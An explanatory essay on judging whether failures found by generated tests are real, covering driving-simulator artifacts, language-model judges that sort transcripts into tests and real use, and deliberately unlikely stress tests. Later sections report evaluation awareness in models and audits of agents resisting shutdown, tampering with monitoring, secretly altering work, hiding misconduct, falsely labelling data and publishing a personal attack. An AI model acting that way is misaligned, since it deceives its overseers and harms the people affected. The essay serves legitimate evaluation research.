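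This support is weaker than it sounds. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved cars with driver assistance, where a human is still responsible for the driving. The other cars could drive themselves, but a person was at the wheel in some of their crashes. The categories are also broad, so a crash report can describe a dry road and a car going straight ahead without recording that another car had cut in 5 m in front of it.

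As with rain in the Californian crash reports, these shares don't show how risky unusual conditions are. Roadworks and earlier incidents accounted for 1.3 percent of the human drivers' crashes, compared with 5 percent for driver-assistance and self-driving cars combined. Abdel-Aty and Ding report that the share was about 7.5 points higher for driver-assistance cars than for self-driving ones, which implies roughly 9 percent for the former and between 1 and 2 percent for the latter. The self-driving share is therefore close to the human one, so the combined figure doesn't show that automated cars in general have particular trouble around roadworks and earlier incidents.

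Evaluators can estimate how often a hazard like roadworks occurs without relying on a model's judgement. Road authorities plan many closures in advance, so evaluators can count how often a fleet would meet one and then vary the cones, signs and traffic. Stranger events may still be worth testing despite the recalls, because a fleet encounters its most frequent problems first. A failure that happens once in a billion miles had only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in Waymo's first 271.3 million miles.

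## How many failures found in driving simulation were artifacts?

The four views disagree about how strictly to check a simulated failure, and the right answer depends partly on how many of the failures found so far were artifacts. Each study looks for a different fault, so no single percentage gives the answer. Researchers have repeated the same test, moved it to another simulator, checked the program that detects collisions, and asked whether the tested car could have avoided the crash. Their figures range from 1 percent to more than 75 percent. A single crash can have several of these faults, so the figures can't be added together.

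### Running the same test again

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same settings. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports that Amini and colleagues found flaky tests to be common in driving simulation and trained classifiers to recognise them from a few runs.

One possible cause is poor synchronisation between the simulator and the driving software. For example, a simulator that runs at 20 frames a second may deliver a camera image one frame late when the computer is busy. The delay is 0.05 s, but the cut-ins have a closing speed of 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks by half a metre in that time. A car that would have avoided the crash with 30 cm to spare now hits the car ahead.

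Some test sets have few flaky tests. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues describe SDC-Scissor, a tool that predicts which tests are unlikely to expose a fault so that engineers can skip them. They found that 1 to 5 percent of their tests were flaky, and discarded these. Flaky tests may make up a larger share of failures than of all tests. If 5 tests in 100 are flaky and 10 of the 100 fail on the first run, up to half of the failures could be flaky.

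Birchler, Rohrbach and colleagues (2024) warn in *SensoDat*, a collection of 32,580 recorded lane-keeping tests, that the test code, not the driving system, may cause a flaky failure. But a flaky failure isn't always an artifact. Computers in real cars can also process an image late, and a car that fails one run in five may do the same on the road. Evaluators can keep this information by recording how often each test fails instead of discarding every flaky test.

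### Searching in two simulators at once

A failure that occurs on every run can still come from the simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco therefore built MultiSim, which searches for failures that occur in more than one simulator. The tested programs only had to keep a car in its lane, so each scenario is a road. Ten numbers describe it: the angles and lengths of its five segments. MultiSim works in rounds:

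1. It generates 20 roads, drives the car along each one in two simulators, and records how far the car strays from the centre of the lane.
2. It favours roads on which the car strays far in both simulators, the two distances are similar, and the shape differs from earlier roads.
3. It swaps sections between the best roads, changes some angles and lengths, and replaces some of the weaker roads with random ones.
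4. It tests the new roads and repeats the process until the time runs out.

The car fails if it strays more than 2.2 m. Suppose that on road A it strays 2.4 m in the first simulator and 0.4 m in the second, and on road B it strays 2.5 m and 2.3 m. A search that used only the first simulator would rate the two roads about equally. MultiSim rates road B higher because the car fails there in both simulators.

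Sorokin and colleagues tested three driving programs with every pair of the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. They then ran a sample of the failures five times each in the simulator that the search hadn't used. A failure counted as valid only if the car failed every time. They compared MultiSim with a search in one simulator, and with an earlier method that searches two simulators separately, reruns each result in the other simulator and merges the two sets.

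| Search method | Further simulators in which a failure had to hold | Average share of valid failures |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 2 | 47% |
| Two separate searches, merged | 1 | 65% |
| Two simulators at once (MultiSim) | 1 | 70% |

The gap between 47 and 70 percent overstates MultiSim's benefit, because failures found with a single simulator had to hold in two others. If each additional simulator independently confirmed 70 percent of failures, 49 percent would hold in both, close to the observed 47 percent. The merged searches are a fairer comparison, and their share of valid failures was only 5 points lower than MultiSim's. MultiSim had a clearer advantage over them in the number of valid failures, finding up to 3.4 times as many.

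More than half of the failures found in one simulator therefore didn't hold in all three. These weren't necessarily all artifacts, because a single pass in any rerun disqualifies a failure. If a car fails on a road 90 percent of the time, it has a 59 percent chance of failing all of five reruns, and only a 35 percent chance of failing all ten reruns required after a search in one simulator.

### Does agreement prove that a failure is valid?

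The confirmation rate also varied widely around the 70 percent average. When MultiSim searched in BeamNG and Donkey, Udacity confirmed about 99 percent of the failures of one driving program but only about 25 percent of another's. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in Udacity couldn't steer as sharply as the cars in the other two. This may make it easier to fail there, in which case confirmation by Udacity is weak evidence. A failure that occurs only in Udacity might also be a correct prediction for a real car with poor steering.

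Simulators can produce the same failure because they share a fault. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. All three simulators show an asphalt road through green grass in sunshine, and they get their roads from the same generator. One example road has a bend with a curvature of 0.24. The radius (one divided by the curvature) is apparently about 4 m, which is tighter than most cars can turn. The car left its lane on this road in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity. If it had left its lane in Udacity too, all three simulators would have produced the same failure, but the bend would have been no more realistic.

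Requiring simulators to agree can also remove real failures. If only one simulator models skids correctly, a real failure caused by skidding may appear only in that simulator.

Some evidence supports relying on agreement between simulators. According to Sorokin and colleagues, Biagiola and colleagues found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a vehicle, better than either did alone. But a digital twin is also a simulation. The MultiSim experiments didn't include a real car either, so they show how well failures transfer between simulators, not to the road.

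Disagreements between simulators are still useful because they show where to look for artifacts. In BeamNG, the car often moved into the left lane shortly before the end of the road, which it didn't do in the other simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that it was reacting to the road's abrupt end, which would make the failure an artifact of the test road.

Other disagreements between simulators may reflect only small differences in the car's behavior. A classifier that Sorokin and colleagues trained to predict disagreements placed them mainly between the roads on which the car failed and those on which it passed. A car that strays 2.1 m in one simulator and 2.3 m in another can get different verdicts although it behaved almost identically. The limit on how far the car may stray is also partly a matter of choice. In *SensoDat*, 39 percent of the tests failed, but Birchler and colleagues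 had set the limit to get a fairly even mix of passes and failures. An evaluator should therefore compare the distances as well as the verdicts.

### A simple simulator and a detailed one

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed driving simulators with simple ones. The detailed simulators model the car's physics closely and can simulate its sensors. The simple ones leave much of this out, which made tests about 2 to 4 times faster. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both kinds with two driving systems, Autoware Mini (a compact relative of Autoware) and FrenetiX (which plans a car's path).

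The simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of scenarios, so when at least one reported a failure, both did only about 4 to 7 percent of the time. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when simulators rarely agree on failures.

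In most of the disagreements, only the detailed simulator reported a failure, so an evaluator who accepted only failures that every simulator reported would have discarded these. The cut-in tests show how much a simple simulator can miss. A cut-in counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.5 s, the value in cut-in C. Searches in the simple simulator tried about 610 scenarios each and found no failures that also occurred in the detailed one. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 scenarios.

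The SimFusion tool learns to predict which scenarios will give the same result in a simple simulator and a detailed one. It runs those scenarios in the simple simulator and the rest in the detailed one. On average, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone, with 31 percent fewer detailed runs.

This more efficient approach can miss failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of the scenarios that the car had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one. The car failed 20 percent of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16 percent of the FrenetiX scenarios. Some of these failures could be artifacts of the detailed simulator, which the researchers used as the reference without comparing it with a real car.

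### Collisions that the simulator missed

A simulator can also fail to report a crash. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested CARLA's collision detector, which reports when the tested car hits something. The tool starts with a collision that the detector reports, such as a car at 20 m/s running into one at 10 m/s. It then changes the distance, speed and angle in small steps, checking at each step whether the three-dimensional boxes around the two road users overlap. If they do and the detector reports nothing, the tool records a missed collision.

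In 36 hours, it found 473 missed collisions of 10 types. They included:

- corner and rear-end collisions with bicycles
- corner collisions with cars ahead
- sideswipes during lane changes
- side impacts at junctions
- collisions with both standing and walking pedestrians

Many of the missed collisions were slight grazes, but in one type the car sent a cyclist flying and the detector still reported nothing. CARLA's developers confirmed all of the misses and quickly fixed some of the faults.

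The tool produced many variations of each type of failure, so the 473 cases represent fewer than 473 separate bugs. It was also looking for such failures, so the count doesn't show how often the detector fails in ordinary testing. DriveFuzz, a general search tool for driving failures, found only 12 in the same time. The overlap check is approximate because a box around a bicycle contains a lot of empty space, so a car can enter the box without touching the bicycle.

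When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, the detector missed 2.8 percent of the generated collisions at an angle setting of zero and 40 percent at one of the extremes. It may therefore miss a larger share of collisions in a search that produces many glancing impacts than in one that produces direct hits.

These bugs make the tested car look safer than it is, so an evaluator who investigates only reported failures will never find them. Fu and colleagues tested version 0.9.13 of CARLA, and *Teach-to-Crash* used 0.9.12. If 0.9.12 has the same bugs, the collision count in *Teach-to-Crash* may be too low.

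### How many crashes were avoidable?

*Teach-to-Crash* compares three generators by the share of their crashes that the tested car could have avoided, using the quick check described earlier. The first is the paper's own generator, which is a pair of language models. The second, ChatScene, also uses a language model. The third, PAFOT, uses a genetic algorithm to move background vehicles between positions around the tested car. CARLA's autopilot drove the car in two set-ups, one at the 60 mph limit and one 20 percent slower. TransFuser drove it in another test.

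| Generator | Autopilot, 60 mph | Autopilot, 48 mph | TransFuser, 60 mph limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teach-to-Crash* | 39.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% | not tested |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% | not tested |

At 60 mph with the autopilot, the check classed most crashes from all three generators as unavoidable. The slower speed doubled the avoidable share for *Teach-to-Crash* and more than tripled it for ChatScene, so a generator's share of avoidable crashes depends partly on speed. The share also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points for *Teach-to-Crash* at 60 mph.

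Part of the increase may come from the check itself, which only considers the last two seconds before the crash. The check requires about 57 m for a car to stop from 60 mph. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at that speed is at most 54 m away when the two seconds begin, so it never has enough room to stop. At 48 mph, the car needs 37 m and starts from up to 43 m away, so it can have enough room. An attentive driver at 60 mph might have braked earlier, but the check doesn't account for this.

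PAFOT's share hardly changed. In some runs, it seems to have placed a vehicle right beside the tested car, which caused a crash almost at once. Driving a little slower would not help much in such a crash.

The check can also overestimate what steering can do, as cut-in C showed, so its errors go in both directions. The choice of check can matter more than the choice of generator. For example, STRIVE's crashes were mostly avoidable by one standard and mostly unavoidable by another.

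### What filters remove

Some generators check their scenarios before anyone uses them, so the number they reject gives another estimate of how common faults are. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) describes a generator that turns recordings of ordinary streets into dangerous scenes for training. It reconstructs the street in three dimensions, moves one of the recorded cars onto a collision course, and works out how the car in training could escape by steering or braking.

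| Step | Scenarios left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in 53 recorded scenes | 1,060 | |
| Search for a drivable collision course | 979 | 81 attempts without a feasible path |
| Selection for variety | 259 | 720 scenarios, to keep the set varied |
| Quality control | 188 | 71 scenarios with unsuitable motion, surroundings or images |

Only 18 percent of the attempts survived, but most of the loss came from the selection for variety, which removed scenarios whether or not they had a fault. The search for a path rejected 8 percent of the attempts, and quality control rejected 27 percent of the scenarios it examined. If quality control had examined all 979 feasible scenarios and rejected the same share, about 711 would have remained. On that assumption, about a third of the attempts were unusable.

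A scene that is unusable for training isn't always impossible. One quality check tests whether recognition software can detect the threatening car in the finished images. This removes badly rendered cars, but it could also remove a car that is hard to see for a realistic reason, which an evaluator may want to test. Theocharous and colleagues also excluded most rear-end approaches because they wanted scenes that call for an active response, although rear-end collisions were the most common type in the Californian crash reports. Some image faults escaped the automatic checks, so people had to inspect the scenes as well.

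Filters that save time by skipping tests can also miss failures. According to Birchler and colleagues, SDC-Scissor's best-performing model selected 80 percent of the tests that exposed a fault, so an engineer who relied on it would not run the other 20 percent.

### An order of checks for a reported failure

These results suggest starting with checks that need only the recording of the failed run, then doing those that need new simulations, and testing on real vehicles last.

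1. **Confirm the event.** Compare the reported collision with the positions and shapes of the vehicles. This can expose a false report, but it doesn't show that the movements before the collision were possible. The evaluator should also check a sample of passes, because a missed collision looks like a pass.
2. **Check the motion.** Compare every vehicle's acceleration with the grip of its tyres, and check that the road itself is drivable. This rejects cut-in D and a bend that is too tight for a car. It can't show whether a real driver would behave in this way, or whether the simulated camera images were right.
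3. **Repeat the test.** Different verdicts show that the result depends on timing or chance. If the car fails five times out of five, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it fails at least 55 percent of the time in that simulator. Repetition can't reveal a simulator fault that occurs on every run.
4. **Replay the crash with a reference driver.** If that driver escapes without knowing in advance what will happen, the crash was avoidable in the simulation. If the driver crashes too, a better one might still have escaped.
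5. **Run the scenario in another simulator.** It should use different physics and produce its images differently. If the car passes there, at least one of the simulators may be wrong, but the result doesn't show which. If the car fails again, a fault in one simulator becomes a less likely explanation, but a fault shared by both remains possible.
6. **Reproduce it on a test track.** This compares the simulated response with that of a real car, using dummies or remote-controlled targets where necessary. A repeated failure is strong evidence of a weakness in the car. If the car passes, differences in the weather, the timing or the behaviour of the target may be the reason.

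None of the six checks shows how often the scenario occurs in real traffic.

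## Can a judge tell a strange real event from an invented one?

An evaluator with thousands of generated scenarios can't run all six checks on each one. It takes less work to have a judge, either a person or a language model, read every scenario and discard the implausible ones before the test. But rare real events also look odd, so a judge that reacts to oddness will discard them along with the artifacts.

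### How an accurate filter can lose most rare events

The numbers in this example are invented. A generator produces 10,000 scenarios: 9,000 ordinary ones, 900 artifacts and 100 rare but plausible events. An "even" filter is right 90 percent of the time for each kind. An "oddness" filter relies on how strange a scenario looks, so it makes fewer mistakes with ordinary scenarios but discards 70 percent of the rare but plausible events.

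| | Generated | Discarded by the even filter | Discarded by the oddness filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios | 9,000 | 900 | 450 |
| Artifacts | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Tail events | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Correct decisions overall | | 90% | 93.9% |

The oddness filter is more accurate overall than the even filter and catches as many artifacts, but it discards seven times as many tail events. Overall accuracy barely reflects this loss because tail events make up only 1 percent of the scenarios. If the tested agent fails in 20 of the 100 tail events, the evaluator can expect to see 18 of those failures after the even filter and 6 after the oddness filter.

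The even filter keeps 90 tail events and 90 artifacts, so a strange scenario that passes is as likely to be an artifact as a real possibility.

### Real conversations that judges took for tests

Whether real judges resemble the oddness filter depends on how they treat strange cases known to be real. Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real use). It sometimes gave very low ratings to real transcripts, including one of the researchers' own coding sessions. The ratings clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so a more lenient threshold would not help much. A real transcript rated 1 would still be classed as a test if the threshold dropped from 5 to 3.

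The judge also compared real transcripts with each other. The set contained 10 coding sessions, 10 chats with harmful requests, and 10 chats in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. Sonnet 4.5 rated the coding sessions most realistic and the harmful chats least realistic, with the third group in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. The sample is small, but every transcript was real, so the ranking can't reflect a difference between real and invented ones. Many safety tests involve harmful requests or vulnerable users, so a filter based on Sonnet 4.5 would tend to remove the cases an evaluator most wants to keep.

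Models seem much less suspicious when nobody asks them. When Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 answered the opening messages of real harmful chats, they mentioned that they might be in a test only about 1 percent of the time. This figure leaves out any suspicion they didn't write down.

Models can also mistake ordinary work for a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether real coding sessions were tests, with about 50 sessions for each combination of judge and coding model. On average, the judges labelled about half of the sessions as tests. The share was 41 percent for sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 and 60 percent for those with Gemini models. The question may have raised these figures by suggesting that a test was likely.

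The same researchers report much better results on a larger set of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Given a random transcript of each kind, a judge assigns the test the higher suspicion score 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the judge. A judge can therefore rank transcripts fairly well even if its yes-or-no verdicts mislabel many real ones as tests, which makes it safer to use for ranking than for filtering. However, only 13 of the 333 real transcripts came from a collection of sessions in which agents had misbehaved, so the result is weak evidence about strange real cases.

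Part of the judges' suspicion came from the tested agent's replies rather than the scenario. In another experiment, the judges saw only the user's first message and one reply. They labelled about 40 percent of the exchanges from GPT sessions as tests when the reply was the judge's own, and about 70 percent when it was GPT's original. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share rose only from 49 to 57 percent. A filter with this bias would discard a scenario because of how the tested agent writes. An evaluator can reduce the problem by showing the judge only the user's messages and the tool replies.

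### Which transcript comes second

The realism win rate is the share of pairings in which a judge picks the generated test as the real transcript. It was meant to avoid the problems of rating transcripts one at a time, but the order of the two transcripts affects the verdict.

Researchers measured this effect in March and April 2026 using ten audits, five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring, and ten real conversations from WildChat. Two judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, each compared every audit with every real conversation three times in each order, or 300 comparisons for each type of audit. Placing the audit second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. In one pair, Sonnet 4.5 described an audit as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as a genuine research project when it came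 second.

The judges also rated each transcript by itself three times, on a scale from 0 to 10. No audit had a higher average than any of the real conversations, so these ratings predict a win rate of 0 percent. The actual win rates, averaged over both orders, were 28 to 45 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4 to 7 percent with Opus 4.5.

The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. This stops an audit from gaining or losing by its position, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling the two transcripts apart. Suppose an audit wins 20 percent of its pairings when it comes first and 60 percent when it comes second. The balanced win rate is 40 percent, which is 20 points above the lower figure, or half the 40-point order effect. For Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation attributes about 15 to 21 points of the balanced win rate to order. Averaging counts a verdict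 that flips with the order as half a win, which would be reasonable if the judge couldn't tell the transcripts apart, but these judges could when they read each one separately. An evaluator should therefore also report how many verdicts flip.

The single ratings may not work as well on strange conversations. The researchers chose real conversations about complex technical tasks, whereas Kissane and colleagues' set included harmful and unusual ones. Ten audits from one pair of models are also a narrow sample.

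### Different judges and different questions

Judges also disagree with each other. In the experiment with real coding sessions, the choice of judge explained 27 percent of the variation in suspicion scores, compared with 11 percent for the choice of coding model.

The judges disagreed about one request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, which included a note that the final message would be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the request as real work because real workplaces also review what people produce. The request did come from a test, but GPT-5.4's argument isn't absurd, and a rule that treats any mention of grading as proof of a test would reject real requests from teachers or managers.

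The wording of the question can matter as much as the judge. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two standard sets of work tasks. It labelled at most 5 percent as tests when asked whether the motive was to get something done or to measure performance, but at least 89 percent of the same transcripts when asked whether they came from a benchmark or from real use. Both answers are defensible, because a test may consist of a realistic task.

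They therefore choose the questions separately for each judge. They try 20 questions on a fifth of the transcripts, keep the combination of up to five that works best, and measure its accuracy on the remaining transcripts. Another option is to average several judges' scores. Ahlqvist and colleagues do this with two models' scores for evaluation awareness, partly because one may refuse to read a transcript, and they compared the judges with human ratings. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, though. All six judges in *EvalDetectBench* found the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

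### Small changes to a driving scenario

Some evaluators also want language models to judge driving scenarios. *Reality Bites* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested how stable such judgements are. The study took 64 simulated scenarios from DeepScenario, each with the tested car and one other vehicle, and made eight variants of each by raising or lowering the other vehicle's position, orientation, speed or turning speed by 1 percent. A model read a description listing these values at half-second intervals and judged whether the scenario was realistic, repeating this ten times for each of the 576 scenarios.

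Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, turned the procedure into a program called DriveRLR and ran it on newer models. If a model accepts the original *a* times out of ten and the variant *b* times, then

robustness score = (a + b) / 2 + min(a, b) − |a − b|.

The score is 20 if the model always accepts both, −5 if it always accepts one and never the other, and 0 if it never accepts either. The formula simplifies to a + b − 1.5 · |a − b|, so it combines how often the model accepts scenarios with how much its answers change. The last column of the table isolates the changes by estimating the average difference between *a* and *b*, assuming the model accepts originals and variants equally often overall.

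| Model | Scenarios accepted | Robustness score | Estimated change, out of 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2024 study) | 79.5% | 12.59 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (2024 study) | 65.7% | 9.48 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B (2024 study) | 47.0% | 5.60 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 10.74 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.7% | 12.37 | 2.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 12.90 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 has the lowest robustness score of the three newer models, even though its answers seem to have changed about as little as Mistral Small's and much less than Llama 4's. Its score is low mainly because it rejected more scenarios. A model that accepted every scenario, including cut-in D, would get a perfect 20.

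It is hard to say whether GPT-5 was wrong to reject 39 percent of the scenarios. Wu and colleagues count every scenario as realistic because DeepScenario's generator had to obey constraints, such as placing new vehicles at a safe distance. They also replayed all the variants made for the 2024 study. But a vehicle in this collection could fly into the air after a collision, so some of the rejections may be correct.

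A 1 percent change isn't always small, either. The positions are map coordinates, so a vehicle 273 m from the origin along one axis, as in one of the published examples, moves 2.7 m. That is about three quarters of a lane's width, which might give a judge good reason to change its answer.

DriveRLR contains no known artifacts, so at best it measures how often a model rejects realistic scenarios. Its developers suggest that a generator could use the robustness score as a target. It would then learn to produce whatever the model readily accepts, which could remove rare events before anyone saw them.

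### What human ratings add

Human judgement is a good standard for whether people can recognise something. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio, 2022) compared automatic checkers with 220 people on generated inputs for three classification tasks. An input was valid if it was recognisable as belonging to the task. The checkers matched the people's judgements with 78 percent accuracy and did worse on feature-rich data. Human judgement is a much weaker standard for whether a rare event can happen, because few people have seen one.

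Judges can find faults in a scenario even when its story is plausible. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) generated 400 scenarios to test whether agents secretly pursue goals of their own. People rated 40 of the scenarios on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 means an expert would find the situation possible but abnormal, and 3 means it could reasonably happen. The agent's role scored 3.88 and the setting 3.83, but the choice of tools scored 2.93 and the solvability of the task 2.70.

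Low solvability matters because the agent should be able to finish its task honestly. If it can't, the test starts to resemble an unavoidable crash, although the agent can still report that the task is impossible. A believable company and job title are easier to write than a task that works with the tools provided.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, rated 200 of the scenarios on the same scale. Its average ratings for the five parts of a scenario were all between 3.10 and 3.43, with the short-term task first and the setting fourth. Averaged the same way, the human scores put the setting first and the task fourth. The researchers describe the two sets of ratings as consistent, but the model hardly distinguished the strong parts from the weak ones. Qwen3-32B had also helped to write the scenarios, so it was partly rating its own work.

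Agreement between people can be misleading too. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,072 scenarios for testing agents, most of them written by a language model. Two annotators each reviewed 160 of the generated scenarios. A scenario passed if the annotator gave at least 3 out of 5 for its realism, its tools and the correctness of its risk label. The annotators reached the same verdict on 147 scenarios, or 91.9 percent.

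The annotators gave 320 verdicts, of which 307 were passes and 13 were fails. They disagreed on 13 scenarios, and each disagreement involved exactly one fail, so they never failed the same scenario. Two people who each passed a random 96 percent of the scenarios would agree about 92 percent of the time. The annotators' agreement is no better than chance, so it doesn't show that they could recognise a bad scenario.

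The scenarios may still be good, since an automatic filter had already removed the weakest and there may have been few faults left to find. But the annotators each spent two hours in total, or about 45 seconds per scenario, which is little time to check whether a scenario's tools and task fit together. Every scenario was also invented, so even perfect agreement would not have shown whether the annotators would accept a strange event that had really happened.

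### How to test a judge

To find out how many rare events a judge would discard, an evaluator has to test it on rare events known to be real and on known artifacts, and score the two groups separately.

For driving, the real events can come from recorded crashes and from incidents such as the robotaxi that drove into a flooded road. For language-model agents, they can come from real sessions in which something unusual happened. Lim and Neo did part of this by including ten sessions with misbehaviour in their comparison set of 30 real sessions, so misbehaviour alone didn't show that a transcript was the test. The evaluator should avoid famous incidents, because a model may recognise them from its training data without judging their plausibility.

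The best artifacts are real records with a single fault added. An evaluator could take a recording of a car cutting into a lane and speed up only its sideways movement until it would need more grip than any tyre has, or change one tool reply so that it contradicts an earlier one. The altered version is otherwise about as strange as the original, so the judge has to find the fault to tell them apart.

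Both groups also need the same format and similar lengths. Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to pick out one audit from many real chats. The judge sometimes cited the audit's length, although real conversations can be long too.

The number of real events limits what the result can show. If a judge accepts all 13 real events, its true rate of false rejection could be as high as 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To lower that limit to 5 percent, it would have to accept 59 out of 59. Asking again about the same events is no substitute for testing more of them, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. In a 2026 comparison of 21 language-model judges on general tasks, two judges in commercial use were highly consistent when asked again but had a strong bias towards one position.

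A judge's reasons can be easier to check than its verdict. If the reason given is that a file reappears after a tool deleted it, the evaluator can confirm the contradiction in the transcript. An explanation that the situation feels staged, with no further detail, gives the evaluator nothing to confirm and little reason to discard the scenario.

Evaluators can also keep testing a filter while they use it by running a random sample of the scenarios it rejects. The oddness filter in the earlier example discards 1,330 scenarios, so a random tenth would be 133 scenarios, including about 7 tail events. The evaluator can apply the six checks to any failures in the sample, and count each genuine one as ten to estimate how many genuine failures the filter removed.

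## What can an unrealistic test still show?

Some evaluators deliberately write implausible scenarios to find out how an agent can fail before anyone knows how often the situation will occur. A plausibility filter would remove many of the tests they care about most.

### The case for unlikely tests

Anthropic advises writers of Petri seeds to begin with a broad list of ideas that "don't need to be immediately plausible". The list can include situations far from ordinary use and behaviour that may only matter in more capable models. Writers then drop the seeds that are redundant, unclear or unlikely to be informative. Anthropic still wants the finished audit to look like real use, whether current or future.

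*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator with a similar aim, which writes scenarios that test for deception, sabotage of research and other failures that may arise as models become more capable. Another language model checks, among other things, whether the situation in each draft would plausibly occur in a real deployment. This requirement is weaker than resemblance to a record, because a scenario can meet it even if nothing similar has happened yet.

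One argument for such tests is that scenarios that seem unrealistic now may become realistic later. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) mentions a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A few years earlier, a judge might well have discarded that scenario as implausible. Developers can also change what an agent is able to do at any time by extending its tools and permissions.

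Another argument for unrealistic tests is that realistic samples usually miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays recent conversations with a new model. In its experiments, the method couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Yet a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures in that time. OpenAI therefore still uses stress tests for rare but severe risks.

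### Searching for the likeliest failure

A stress test can also account for probability. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. They point out that a search can almost always reach some failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Engineers learn more from a failure that depends less on coincidence.

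At each time step t, the search chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as another driver's movement or an error in a sensor reading. Let p(xₜ) be the natural probability of that disturbance in the current situation. The search maximises

p(x₀) · p(x₁) · p(x₂) · …, on condition that the run ends in a failure.

A reinforcement-learning program searches for this sequence by trial and error. Its reward is log p(xₜ) at each step, plus a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure. If the run ends without a failure, the distance by which it missed one is subtracted instead. Adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. The bonus must be large enough that any failure scores higher than any near miss.

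Suppose two runs end in a crash. One needs three unusual events with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, which gives a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. The other needs a single violent swerve with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The logarithms of the first run's probabilities add up to −9.2, while the second run's logarithm is −11.5, so the search ranks the first run higher. Cut-in D, the impossible lane change, could never rank first if the traffic model gives it a probability of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

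The search uses natural probabilities only to rank failures, which is a middle position between ignoring probability and estimating a failure rate. An error that affects all the probabilities equally does not change the ranking.

The most likely single run also doesn't have to belong to the most common type of failure. One type of crash might happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, while another might happen in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million. The most likely single run is then a crash of the first type, but the second type is 100 times more common.

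Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. They had only a compiled version of the system and couldn't see its internal state, so the search controlled the seed of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same events, which made every failure repeatable. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, and *ICR-Drive* (2026) cites it as an efficient way to find failures.

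Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the most likely crash is often one the car couldn't have avoided. At a simulated pedestrian crossing, for example, a pedestrian may walk into a stopped car. The researchers therefore changed the reward so that a crash counted only if the car had broken formal driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run.

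Corso and colleagues then sampled 1,000 runs from each version of the search. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. With the new reward, the car responded improperly at some point in every crash, and in most crashes it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these crashes, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian stepped out. Rewarding probability alone had not led the search to the useful failures, so they had to add a requirement about the car's behavior.

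### What a striking transcript shows

Lynch and colleagues used Petri to look for serious misconduct by agents in simulated workplaces. In the cases they present, agents secretly altered their work, helped a user hide financial misconduct, falsely labeled data, or coached an employee to disclose confidential information. The researchers regard these cases as early warning signs, not forecasts. They argue that how much a transcript should change anyone's view of the risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would act the same way outside a test.

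A test can meet one of these conditions without the other. A model may behave unusually well in a commonplace scenario because it recognises the test, or it may act as it would in real use but in a situation that no company would create.

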